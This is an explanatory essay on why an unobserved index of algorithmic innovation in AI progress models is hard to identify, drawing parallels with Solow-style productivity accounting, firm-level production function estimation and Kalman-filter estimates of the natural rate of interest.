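# Estimating an unobserved index of innovation in models of AI progress

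## What an index of innovation is and why performance data do not fix it

An index of innovation is a single number that sums up the cumulative effect of many research innovations on what a field can achieve. Models of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually contain one. Researchers can estimate how many arithmetic operations went into training an AI system and record its test scores, but they cannot directly measure the quality of its design, training method and data. They infer that quality from performance, crediting innovation with any improvement that extra computing power does not explain. Statisticians call a quantity that can be observed only through its effects a latent variable. Economists faced the same difficulty much earlier, when they tried to infer technical change from records of output, labour and capital.

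An index of innovation is inferred, so two researchers with the same data but different assumptions can get very different rates of innovation. In some cases, no amount of additional data of the same kind would settle which of them is right.

### The model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Much quantitative work folds the last two into one index and writes

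C = F(A × T).

Here T is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. C is the model's capability, which is also unobserved, so researchers estimate it from test scores. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen since a reference date. F is an increasing function. The product A × T is effective compute, the amount of training compute that the same capability would have required with the algorithms of the reference date. If A equals 5, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves a capability that would have required 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the reference date.

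Anson Ho's essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the model with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Each training recipe traces out a rising line. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the logarithm of the gain in A. Ho warns that this picture is too simple, because it assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a consequence of the same assumption. If A and T enter only as a product, a one per cent rise in either has the same effect on capability, so an economist who has estimated the response to compute can use that estimate for algorithms too.

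Effective compute alone is often enough to describe the past. It is also enough for a forecaster who expects hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to keep growing as before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies their growth into a single rate, which it conservatively puts at about tenfold a year. Separating A from T matters when the two may grow differently in future. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens to capability if developers scale up their training runs more slowly than they have recently. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson simulates AI systems taking over AI research while compute stays constant, so all the progress in his model comes from software. He has to assume what share of recent progress came from software, and he uses one half. The split also matters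 for regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a legal limit on T becomes less effective as A rises, and cites estimates that A grows between 3 and 60 times a year.

### A unit borrowed from compute

Suppose a researcher had an index of innovation, I, and a formula that predicted capability from I and T. She could replace I with its square, or with any other increasing function of it, and adjust the formula so that every predicted score stayed the same. The claim that "innovation doubled last year" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit. This choice is a normalisation, a convention that fixes the zero point and unit of a latent variable because the data do not determine them.

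Compute equivalence gives A a unit. T is measured in FLOP, and in the product A × T, doubling A means any change that has the same effect as doubling T. Replacing A with its square would therefore break the equation. Only the starting value of A is still arbitrary, and modellers set it to 1 at the reference date.

The scale for capability is arbitrary in a similar way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates capability from scores on 38 benchmarks. In its formula, a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps unchanged, and stretching the whole scale leaves the predicted scores unchanged if the slopes shrink to match. The paper therefore fixes the scale by setting the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and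 its difficulty to 0. This choice need not affect A, because algorithmic efficiency compares models of equal capability, and two models that are equal on one scale are equal on any other.

A compute equivalent, however, is always relative to a reference point. Anson Ho's 2024 post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses the choices involved. An early study by Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the ImageNet test. They might have found a very different pace had they picked another level of accuracy. In later work that Ho cites, the time for the required compute to halve varies by a factor of ten depending on the threshold. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of that later work, explains the direction of the effect. Early designs can reach an easy threshold with more compute, so much of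 the progress is attributed to compute. At a hard threshold, early designs might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all of the progress.

The trend also depends on the metric. Ho notes that perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, has fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text a model can take in at once grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply. Fitting a statistical model across many performance levels avoids the choice of a single threshold, but it requires a lot of data and assumes a particular formula for the effect of scale.

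Ho also asks whether to scale the old algorithms up until they match the new ones, or scale the new ones down until they match the old. Under C = F(A × T) the two methods give the same answer, because the line moves by the same distance everywhere. The answers differ when the slopes differ. Suppose an old design gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 10, and they tie at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP the new design is 20 points ahead. The old one would need 10²⁸ FLOP to catch up, which implies a gain of 10,000 times. But the new design can match the old one's score at 10²⁴ FLOP with only 10²² FLOP, which implies a gain of 100 times. New algorithms may also save compute at lower scores without raising the best attainable score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% takes less compute every year while the best attainable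 score stays at 75%.

Estimated efficiency growth also depends on the choice of reference design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f rather than a number: the new design with compute T/f(T) performs as well as the old design with compute T. The simple model requires f to be constant. They then consider a hypothetical series of models, each trained with more compute than the last. All are Transformers (the network design behind today's language models) of a type that activates only part of the network at a time. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, an older recurrent design. Relative to ordinary Transformers, it does not grow, because the gain stays at a factor of two. The two growth rates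 differ because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get larger.

A reader of Davidson's paper asked whether, after a change of paradigm, the definition might give an answer of "infinity" because no amount of compute would let the old design match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case, noting that their function may be undefined where an old algorithm's performance levels off. Davidson replied with a less extreme case, in which each doubling of compute under a new paradigm adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase adds today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so an advance worth ten orders of magnitude of compute under the old paradigm is worth about one under the new. The same advance is therefore an enormous rise in effective compute when measured from the old paradigm, but a modest one when measured from the new.

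### What lands in A and what lands in T

Even with the reference fixed, some innovations never enter the index. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes engineers who work to raise hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Utilisation tends to fall as chips get faster and developers link more of them together, because the chips spend more time waiting for data. Byrnes imagines a company that runs at 60% utilisation, drops to 40% after buying more chips, and recovers to 60% through clever programming. An outsider sees the same utilisation as last year and a larger T, and concludes that algorithmic progress was zero. Five published figures from 2019 to 2025, collected by a commenter on the post, lie between 30% and 55% with no steady rise, which fits his account.

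The work still contributes to T, which would have been smaller without it. Byrnes is concerned about people who count it as both algorithmic progress and compute. If the company records its recovery from 40% to 60% as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and an analyst multiplies that by the full growth in compute, the product includes the same improvement twice. He would count it under compute. That is a sound bookkeeping rule, but it means that A can stay flat even when a great deal of research succeeds.

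The way analysts count compute can also credit A with gains that came from compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's own training run, so T leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The saving then looks like an efficiency gain of thirty times or more, even though it required training BERT first.

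### One record, several rates of innovation

Suppose now that all these choices are settled. Training compute grows 4 times a year, and the best score on some scale of capability rises 10 points a year. Assume that both figures are exact, and that F is a straight line in logarithms:

C = k log₁₀(A × T) + constant,

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth. A rise of 10 points then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 10^(10/k) a year. Compute supplies a factor of 4, and algorithmic efficiency has to supply the rest:

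yearly growth of A = 10^(10/k) ÷ 4.

If tenfold compute adds 10 points, effective compute grows tenfold a year and A grows 2.5 times. If it adds only 5 points, the same 10-point rise requires a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and A grows 25 times. Ho and colleagues note the same pattern in their own estimates, where the less compute helps, the more of the observed improvement they have to attribute to efficiency.

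| Points per tenfold compute (k) | Yearly growth of effective compute | Yearly growth of A | Points gained a year if T stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 | 4× | 1× (none) | 0 |
| 10 | 10× | 2.5× | 4 |
| 5 | 100× | 25× | 7 |

Each row fits the record perfectly. The reason is that log₁₀ T goes up by 0.6 every year, so that compute and the calendar are in effect one variable in two different units. Statisticians call this collinearity: two explanatory variables move so closely together that nobody can tell their effects apart. The record fixes only a sum,

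0.6k + k log₁₀(yearly growth of A) = 10,

which is one equation with two unknowns. Thirty more years on the same path would supply thirty more copies of it. In the language of statistics the growth of A is not identified, since identification asks whether unlimited data of the given kind would single out one value.

Normalising A by setting it to 1 in some base year cannot determine which row of the table is right, because it only chooses between equivalent descriptions of the same world. The differences between the rows are real, as the last column shows. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 4 a year, all three rows imply a gain of another 10 points next year. If compute stops growing, they imply gains of 0, 4 and 7 points.

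That column assumes that A keeps growing at the same pace when T stops growing. Commenters on *Revisiting algorithmic progress* disagreed about this. One argued that a halt to ever-larger training runs would at most roughly double the time to a given capability, because researchers find better algorithms through many small experiments. Another objected that experiments use compute, so compute causes algorithmic progress, and no breakdown of past growth can show what a halt would do. The first replied that a ban on the largest runs would leave plenty of compute for small ones. They disagree about whether discoveries depend on the size of the biggest run or on the total compute available for experiments, and a series for A and T is not enough to tell which is right.

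To choose between the rows, a researcher needs a model trained with an unusual amount of compute for its algorithms. For example, a model built with this year's algorithms and a tenth of this year's usual compute should score 10 points below the frontier if k is 10, and 5 points below if k is 5. Developers sometimes release models of several sizes that share a training recipe, and both Ho and colleagues and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use such families to isolate the effect of compute. Other examples are scarce. Nobody has published what GPT-4's recipe would have achieved with ten times the compute, and developers have little reason to perfect today's methods for tiny amounts of compute.

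A small model from a different developer is a poor substitute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose their compute based on the quality of their algorithms, which outsiders cannot see. This creates selection bias. In the example above, suppose the true value of k is 5, and the developers with a tenth of the compute also have worse algorithms, which lowers their performance by a further 5 points. An analyst who compares them with the frontier sees a gap of 10 points, concludes that k is 10, and reports that A grows by a factor of 2.5 a year when the correct factor is 25. If the small developers had better algorithms, the analyst would instead underestimate k and overestimate the growth of A.

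### Unit, variation and form

Three different faults can thus spoil an estimate of A, and they have different cures.

A has no natural unit, so its measured growth depends on how it is defined. Two studies that use different reference designs can report different rates and both be correct, and no experiment will reconcile them until they use the same design, performance level and scale. A separate problem is that compute and algorithms have advanced together, so the historical data cannot identify the growth of A even when it has a definite value. Solving this problem requires data in which compute and algorithms vary separately, either from model families or from experiments that retrain old designs.

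A wrong functional form is harder to notice, because more data make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. C = F(A × T) assumes that an innovation saves the same factor of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say that innovations could change k, but that they lack the data to test for it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests for such a change by relating scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad examination for language models, to the logarithm of training compute and allowing the slope to differ between periods. The slopes in later periods are all steeper than in the base period, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and the paper finds no evidence of a meaningful shift. The test is weak, because the base slope of 0.642 has a standard error of 0.252, and with that much noise it could easily miss a real steepening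 of moderate size.

Thin variation can also hide a wrong form. The product A × T treats algorithms and compute as substitutes at a fixed rate, so that a tenfold better algorithm always makes up for a tenfold smaller budget. When a reader asked whether the data behind *Revisiting algorithmic progress* supported this, one of the study's authors replied that the model assumes it and that nothing in the data had shown it. His argument uses a standard formula from economics, in which a parameter ρ governs how well one input can replace another. With equal weights, and in units that make A and T equal for a typical model, output is (½A^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ), and its logarithm is approximately

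½ log(A × T) + (ρ/8)(log A − log T)².

The leading term depends only on the product, as in the simple model. Only the squared term reflects substitution, and it is close to zero for nearly all models because they have the usual balance of algorithms and compute. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input hurts more than the product alone would imply, but the loss appears only when the inputs are far out of balance. He therefore cautioned against using the fitted model to predict the performance of systems with unusual combinations of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. Freezing compute while algorithms kept improving would soon produce such a combination.

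## Total factor productivity: technical change measured as a residual

Total factor productivity is an economy's output per unit of input, with labour and capital combined into one measure. Economists treat its growth as an index of technical change. They subtract from output growth the part that growth in labour and capital can account for, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to better technique. The standard method comes from Robert Solow's *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957).

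### Solow's accounting

Let Y be output, K capital, L hours of work and Z the level of technique (Solow's own letter was A). Solow assumed that

Y = Z × F(K, L),

so that better technique multiplies the output of every combination of capital and labour. Over a short period,

growth of Y = growth of Z + e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L.

Here e_K is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by one per cent. The elasticity for labour, e_L, is defined the same way. Statisticians can estimate Y, K and L but do not observe the elasticities.

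Solow took them from the distribution of income. Consider a firm that cannot influence the wage or the price of its product. It keeps hiring until one more hour of work produces output worth exactly the hourly wage, so the extra output from that hour equals the wage divided by the price. Multiplying by L/Y turns this into an elasticity:

e_L = (wage × L) ÷ (price × Y).

The right-hand side is labour's share of income, which appears in the national accounts. The same reasoning makes e_K equal to capital's share, s_K. If the two shares add up to one, the formula simplifies to

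growth of Z = growth of output per hour − s_K × growth of capital per hour.

Solow applied it to the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949, and reduced the capital stock in line with unemployment to allow for idle machines. Between 1910 and 1911, output per hour rose from 61.6 to 64.7 cents in 1939 prices, or 5.0%. Capital per hour rose from $2.10 to $2.17, or 3.3%, and capital's share of income was 0.33. Capital accounts for 0.33 × 3.3 = 1.1 percentage points of the growth in output, and the remaining 3.9 points are technical change. For the previous year, the same calculation gives a fall of nearly 2%, because output per hour dipped while capital per hour rose. Firms presumably had not lost technical knowledge, but the residual includes anything that changes output without changing the measured inputs.

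From 1909 to 1949, Solow's index rose by about 81%, while output per hour roughly doubled, from 62.3 cents to $1.275. Dividing the 1949 figure by 1.81 gives 70.5 cents, which is what output per hour would have been with the extra capital but the technique of 1909. Capital thus accounts for about one eighth of the increase, and Solow attributed the other seven eighths to technical change.

### What the shares assume

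*Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes, identifies two fundamental assumptions in this method. The first is that firms pay each input its marginal product, the value of what one more unit of that input adds. The second is that production has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

The first assumption fails when firms have market power. If a firm charges 20% more than the cost of producing one more unit, its wage bill as a share of revenue is labour's output elasticity divided by 1.2, so the income share understates labour's contribution. Shares of total cost avoid this problem because a cost-minimising firm that cannot influence input prices spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, whatever price it charges for its product.

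Using cost shares still requires the second assumption, because cost shares always add up to one, whereas the elasticities add up to the degree of returns to scale. If 1% more of every input raises output by 1.1%, each elasticity is 1.1 times the input's cost share. If all inputs grow by 3% a year, the residual includes 0.3 percentage points a year that come from scale, not technique.

Official accounts sometimes show a gap between income and cost. Stewart and Li's *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable* analyses Canadian business data for 1961 to 2012, in which labour received 60.9% of output on average and the cost of capital came to 36.8%, leaving 2.3% unassigned. The statisticians who built the accounts suggested that imperfect competition, economies of scale or missing inputs such as intangible assets could explain the difference. The gap alone is not enough to determine which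 explanation is right, and each would require a different correction to Z.

### How much of the residual is mismeasured input

A year before Solow's paper, *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) reached a similar result over a longer period. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, American output per head roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell by 6% and capital per head tripled. With labour and capital weighted by their incomes in the 1920s, total input per head rose by only 14%, so output per unit of input rose by some 250%. Abramovitz called this "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

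His index also depended on the weights. When he moved the base period to 1869–78, when capital was more expensive relative to labour, he calculated a 44% rise in inputs and a 175% rise in productivity from the same records. He thought this overstated the effect, since output should then also be valued at the older prices, which would probably make output grow faster. The base year of a single series sets only its unit, but when several series are combined, it also determines how much each one counts.

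Abramovitz expected better measurement to shrink the residual. Hours of work were not adjusted for the falling share of teenagers and old men in the labour force, and conventional capital left out spending on health, education and research. Total output had also grown about thirteenfold, so some of the apparent gain in productivity could have come from producing on a larger scale. Even after these corrections, he expected a large part of growth to remain unexplained.

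In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) went further and proposed that an accurate count of inputs would leave almost no residual. They started from a conventional estimate for the American private economy between 1945 and 1965, when output grew about 3.5% a year, and made five successive corrections.

| Correction, added to those above | Productivity growth, % a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs, % |
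|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52.4 |
| Combine types of input and output by their value shares | 1.49 | 54.3 |
| Correct the prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0 |
| Count how intensively firms use labour and capital | 0.96 | 71.6 |
| Weight capital goods by rental cost | 0.58 | 82.7 |
| Weight workers by the pay of their education group | 0.10 | 96.7 |

The price correction shows how the choice of a price measure can create apparent productivity growth. The national accounts measured the price of most new buildings by the cost of labour and materials. As builders became more efficient, that cost rose faster than the price of a finished building, so the accounts understated how much was built and therefore how much capital firms had. The correction for rental cost reflects that short-lived equipment has to earn more each year, per dollar of purchase price, than a building that lasts for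 decades.

The larger corrections rest on thin evidence. To estimate how intensively firms used their capital, Jorgenson and Griliches took the trend in the use of electric motors in manufacturing and applied it to the whole economy. They considered the use of such long-term trends the most serious weakness of their study. Their adjustment for education used data on men only. The starting date also affects the final figure. After all the corrections, productivity growth is 0.72% a year when the period begins in 1953, compared with 0.10% when it begins in 1945, though they described the effect of changing the dates as slight. Later economists mostly concluded that measurement errors mattered but could not fully explain the residual.

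Jorgenson and Griliches argued that people accumulate knowledge at a cost, as they do any other kind of capital. They meant their residual to capture only the advances that came free, so a small residual would not have meant that knowledge was unimportant. When economists count more forms of learning as inputs, the residual captures less of total innovation.

### One history, two technologies

Solow assumed that technical change is neutral, meaning that it raises the productivity of capital and labour in the same proportion. If it is biased towards one of them, the residual is an average of two rates of improvement. Separating these rates requires the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to capital.

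Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that an economist cannot determine both σ and the bias from a single economy's history, even with complete records of output, inputs and prices. Another production function, with a different σ or a different bias, would have generated the same records.

An example shows why. In a common formula for production, the growth of capital's income relative to labour's is

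((σ − 1)/σ) × (growth of K/L + growth of capital's efficiency − growth of labour's efficiency).

Suppose that capital per hour grows by 2% a year and capital's income grows 1% a year faster than labour's. Capital receives a third of total income, and the residual is 2% a year. If σ is 2, the fraction in the formula is ½, and these figures fit if both inputs become 2% more efficient each year. If σ is ½, the fraction is −1, and the same figures fit if labour becomes 3% more efficient each year and capital's efficiency doesn't change. The residual is still 2%, because labour receives two thirds of income and two thirds of 3% is 2%.

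Once capital per hour stops growing, the division of income stays the same under the first account, but under the second, capital's income starts to grow 3% a year faster than labour's. The residual therefore describes past growth correctly under either account but does not determine what happens when the mix of inputs changes.

Economists can restore identification by assuming that the bias is zero or constant, which lets them estimate σ from changes in relative prices and inputs. They cannot test either assumption on the same data without already knowing σ. They can instead set σ to 1, but relative income shares then have to stay constant, and improvements in capital and in labour become indistinguishable. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* explains that the alternative to these assumptions is to find changes in wages or the cost of capital that are independent of the bias, for example by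 comparing plants that face different wages.

Restrictions that appear to work on one dataset can fail on another. Klump, McAdam and Willman let the efficiency of each input follow a smooth curve over time and estimated the production function together with equations for the incomes of labour and capital. They obtained encouraging results for the United States and the euro area. When Stewart and Li applied the model to fifty years of Canadian data, the measure of fit peaked at several different parameter values, and they could not reliably separate substitution from bias. They concluded that their results were an instance of the impossibility theorem, which the model had not overcome.

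### Firms that know their own productivity

Data on many firms seem to offer a way round the reliance on income shares, because an economist can estimate the elasticities by comparing firms with different inputs. In logarithms, the usual equation is

y = b_K k + b_L l + ω + ε.

Here y, k and l are the logarithms of a firm's output, capital and labour, and b_K and b_L are the elasticities. The term ω is productivity that the manager knows but the economist does not, and ε is noise that neither can foresee.

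Marschak and Andrews pointed out in 1944 that managers take ω into account when they choose their inputs. Suppose b_L is 0.6 and two firms have the same capital. The second is 10% more productive, so its manager hires 20% more labour, and its output is about 0.6 × 20 + 10 = 22% higher. An economist who compares the two firms divides 22 by 20 and concludes that b_L is 1.1. With that elasticity, the extra labour accounts for the whole difference in output, so the estimated productivity gap is zero. Data on more firms of the same kind would make the estimate of b_L more precise but would not correct its bias.

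Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, used a second decision by the manager to reveal ω. If more productive firms always invest more than equally large but less productive ones, then a firm's investment i and its capital k together determine its productivity, and some unknown function h(i, k) can stand in for ω. The method has two stages:

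1. The economist regresses output on labour and a flexible function of investment and capital. This function absorbs ω, so the coefficient on labour is no longer biased. It also absorbs the direct effect of capital, and, as the teaching text *Production Functions and Productivity* notes, the capital coefficient is still tangled up inside it.
2. The economist assumes that productivity this year depends on productivity last year plus a surprise. Last year's decisions fixed this year's capital, so capital should be unrelated to the surprise. The right value of b_K is the one that makes them unrelated.

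Olley and Pakes also corrected for plant closures. A plant with a lot of capital can survive a spell of low productivity that would close a smaller one, so large plants look less productive among the survivors than they would in the full population.

The method requires ω to be the only hidden influence on investment. If a firm invests because it expects strong demand or can borrow cheaply, using h(i, k) wrongly attributes that investment to productivity. Investment must also rise strictly with productivity, and zero investment shows only that a firm's productivity is below some level.

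Olley and Pakes described the estimates obtained under these conditions as "markedly different and more plausible" than those from traditional methods. They found that productivity in the industry grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants. An index for a whole industry can therefore rise even if no individual plant improves.

The main later criticism, made in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015), is that the first stage can suffer from functional dependence. If managers choose labour knowing only k and ω, and i and k reveal ω, then labour is a function of i and k. Once the regression includes a flexible function of i and k, no separate variation in labour remains from which to estimate its coefficient. This collinearity is exact, so a larger sample does not help. The paper instead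 uses the first stage only to remove the noise ε and estimates the labour coefficient in the second stage, where assumptions about the timing of decisions supply the missing information.

Another weakness of firm data is that most of them record sales rather than physical output. Sales depend on prices, which depend on demand, so a firm with a fashionable product looks technically efficient. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) show that when firms have market power, researchers cannot recover the elasticity of output from revenue data alone without further assumptions about functional form. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and traces it to the role of demand in setting prices.

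Patents record invention more directly. A patent count needs no production function, but it gives a trivial modification the same weight as a major discovery. Owners let many patents lapse rather than pay the renewal fee, while a few patents are worth a great deal. Firms also keep some inventions secret, and how often they patent varies between industries and over time, so the count can rise without any increase in the value of what people invent.

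### Counterparts in the AI model

In C = F(A × T), capability corresponds to output, training compute to capital and labour, and algorithmic efficiency to Solow's Z. The equivalent of the elasticity is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. It cannot be read from income shares, because nobody divides a model's score into payments to algorithms and to compute (cost shares can help with the inputs to AI research, which is a separate problem). Compute that analysts leave out of T, such as the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation, inflates A just as unmeasured schooling inflated the early residuals. The nearest equivalent of biased technical change is scale dependence, in which an innovation saves a larger or smaller factor of compute in bigger training runs. Data from a single frontier path cannot separate this from curvature in F. Developers who choose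 T knowing the quality of their algorithms create the same selection bias as Marschak and Andrews's managers. Correcting it with a method like Olley and Pakes's would require a recorded decision that rises with A and has no other hidden cause. Counts of AI papers or patents could serve as a proxy for A, but they would not show how much compute each idea saves.

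## The natural rate of interest: an unobserved trend estimated with a filter

Solow's method attributes every change in the residual to technique, including the fall of nearly 2% between 1909 and 1910. An alternative is to assume that the hidden quantity drifts slowly and that each year's figure measures it with error. Forecasters usually write this as a state-space model, which has one equation for how the hidden quantity (the state) moves and another for how the data depend on it.

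The natural rate of interest is the short-term interest rate, after subtracting expected inflation, at which output settles at its sustainable level and inflation stays steady. A central bank slows the economy by setting its rate above the natural rate and stimulates it by setting its rate below. Nobody observes the natural rate, so economists infer it from what happens to output and inflation at the rates central banks choose.

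### A drifting level seen with noise

The simplest state-space model has a hidden level x and an observation y:

x_t = x_{t−1} + v_t

y_t = x_t + e_t

The drift v_t is a random step that permanently changes the level. The noise e_t affects only one observation. Both have mean zero and are independent of each other and over time.

The Kalman filter is a procedure for updating the estimate of x after each observation:

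new estimate = old estimate + gain × (y_t − old estimate).

The old estimate is also the forecast of y_t, so the bracket contains the surprise. The gain lies between 0 and 1. It equals P/(P + R), where P is the error variance of the forecast of x, and R is the variance of the noise. Each observation reduces the error variance by the factor (1 − gain), and then the next step of drift adds its own variance, Q. The two effects eventually balance, and the gain settles at

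gain = (√(q² + 4q) − q) ÷ 2, where q = Q/R.

If drift and noise have equal variances, q is 1 and the gain is about 0.62, so a surprise of 10 points moves the estimate by 6.2 points. If q is 0.01, the gain is about 0.095 and the same surprise moves the estimate by about 1 point. After a permanent shift in the level, the estimate covers more than half the distance to the new level after one observation with the larger gain, but needs seven observations with the smaller one.

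The variance ratio also determines how precise the estimate appears. Once the gain has settled, the error variance of the updated estimate is the gain times R. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate's standard error is 7.9 points when q is 1 and 3.1 points when q is 0.01. An economist who assumes too little drift therefore gets an estimate that responds slowly and looks more precise than it is.

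A filtered estimate uses only the observations up to its own date. A smoothed estimate also uses later observations, which help show whether a surprise was drift or noise. When q is 0.01, using them lowers the standard error in the middle of a long record from 3.1 points to 2.2. A forecaster starts from the end of the record, where there are no later observations, so the smoothed and filtered estimates are the same.

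### Why the estimated drift is often zero

Economists usually have to estimate Q and R from the same data as the level. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. When the true drift is small, it often sets Q to exactly zero, which makes the estimated level constant. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) calls this the pile-up problem.

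It arises because a record with little drift looks much like pure noise. By chance, some records wander even less than pure noise usually does. The documentation for Estima's software replication, *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, notes that the likelihood can then peak at a negative variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate stops at zero.

Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, reported how often this happens. The table gives the percentage of simulated records, each with 500 observations, in which the estimated drift was zero. One version of maximum likelihood estimates the starting level, and the other averages over its possible values.

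| True drift, as % of noise (standard deviations) | Maximum likelihood, starting level estimated | Maximum likelihood, starting level averaged | Median-unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 66 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 | 24 |
| 2 | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The last column shows Stock and Watson's remedy, an estimator that is as likely to be too high as too low. It starts with a statistic that tests whether the level is constant, for example by comparing averages before and after each possible break. They simulated this statistic for many sizes of drift and tabulated the median for each. The estimate is the size of drift whose median matches the statistic from the real data. The estimate can still be zero, and it is less accurate than maximum likelihood when the drift is large.

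They applied both methods to the growth of American output per head from 1947 to 1995. One version of maximum likelihood put the drift at zero, which implies that trend growth was 1.8% a year throughout. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates implies that trend growth fell by about 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. However, the six test statistics they tried gave different amounts of drift, one of them zero, and none rejected constant growth at the 10% level. The remedy removes a bias towards zero but cannot supply information that the record lacks. (A Bayesian would instead put a prior on the variance ratio.)

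### How output and inflation reveal the natural rate

The standard model of the natural rate comes from Laubach and Williams (2003), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*. Let r be the actual real interest rate, r* the natural rate, and the output gap the percentage by which output exceeds potential, the level consistent with stable inflation. Two equations connect the hidden quantities to the data:

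- The output gap depends on its own values in the previous two quarters, on the average of r − r* over those quarters, and on noise.
- Inflation depends on its own past values, the previous quarter's output gap, import and oil prices, and noise.

Three further equations describe the state. Potential output grows at a trend rate g, with occasional permanent shocks to its level. Trend growth g itself drifts. The natural rate is

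r* = c × g + z,

where c is a constant and z is a drifting term for everything else that affects the natural rate, such as households' willingness to save.

The filter uses inflation to estimate the output gap, the difference between output and its potential, and then compares the gap's movements with the interest rate to estimate r*. If inflation rises and import and oil prices don't explain the rise, output is probably above potential. If r is 3% and the gap keeps rising by more than its past values predict, 3% must be stimulating the economy, so r* is above 3%. The model treats a brief deviation from the predicted gap as noise and a lasting one as a change in r*.

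In their 2001 working paper, Laubach and Williams fitted the model to American data from 1961 to 2000 (160 quarters). Their maximum likelihood estimates of the drift in g and z were both zero, so they used Stock and Watson's method instead. For trend growth, the test statistic was 1.51. Stock and Watson's table gives a median of 1.42 when λ is 6 and 1.76 when λ is 7, where λ is the ratio of drift to noise (in standard deviations) times the number of observations. Interpolating gives a λ of about 6.3, and dividing by 160 gives a ratio of 0.039. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0, which would mean constant trend growth, to 0.103.

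The same procedure gave a ratio of 0.071 for z, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.117. This ratio measures the drift in z by its effect on the output gap. Laubach and Williams re-estimated the model at both ends of the interval.

| Assumed ratio for z | Highest r*, 1965 (%) | Lowest r*, 1992 (%) | Average standard error (points) | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 3.75 | 2.62 | 1.09 | −362.2 |
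| 0.071 | 4.52 | 1.28 | 1.98 | −362.9 |
| 0.117 | 4.90 | 0.42 | 2.38 | −363.0 |

The natural rate fell by 1.1 points between 1965 and 1992 in the first row and by 4.5 points in the last. The log likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits, are nearly equal, and Laubach and Williams concluded that they could not tell from the data which version was better. The first row has the smallest standard error mainly because z is assumed to hardly move. Even the middle row's standard error of 2 points is large for a quantity whose estimates stay within a 3.2-point range over forty years.

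### A nearly flat link

Much of this uncertainty comes from the weak effect of interest rates on output. In the middle version of the model, a real rate 1 point above r* lowers the next quarter's output gap by only 0.10 points, while the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.36 points. Even if the gap were known exactly, an estimate of r* from one quarter's data would therefore have a standard error of 0.36/0.10, or about 3.5 points. If the effect were half as large, the standard error would be 7 points. If the effect were zero, every value of r* would fit equally well, so r* would not be identified.

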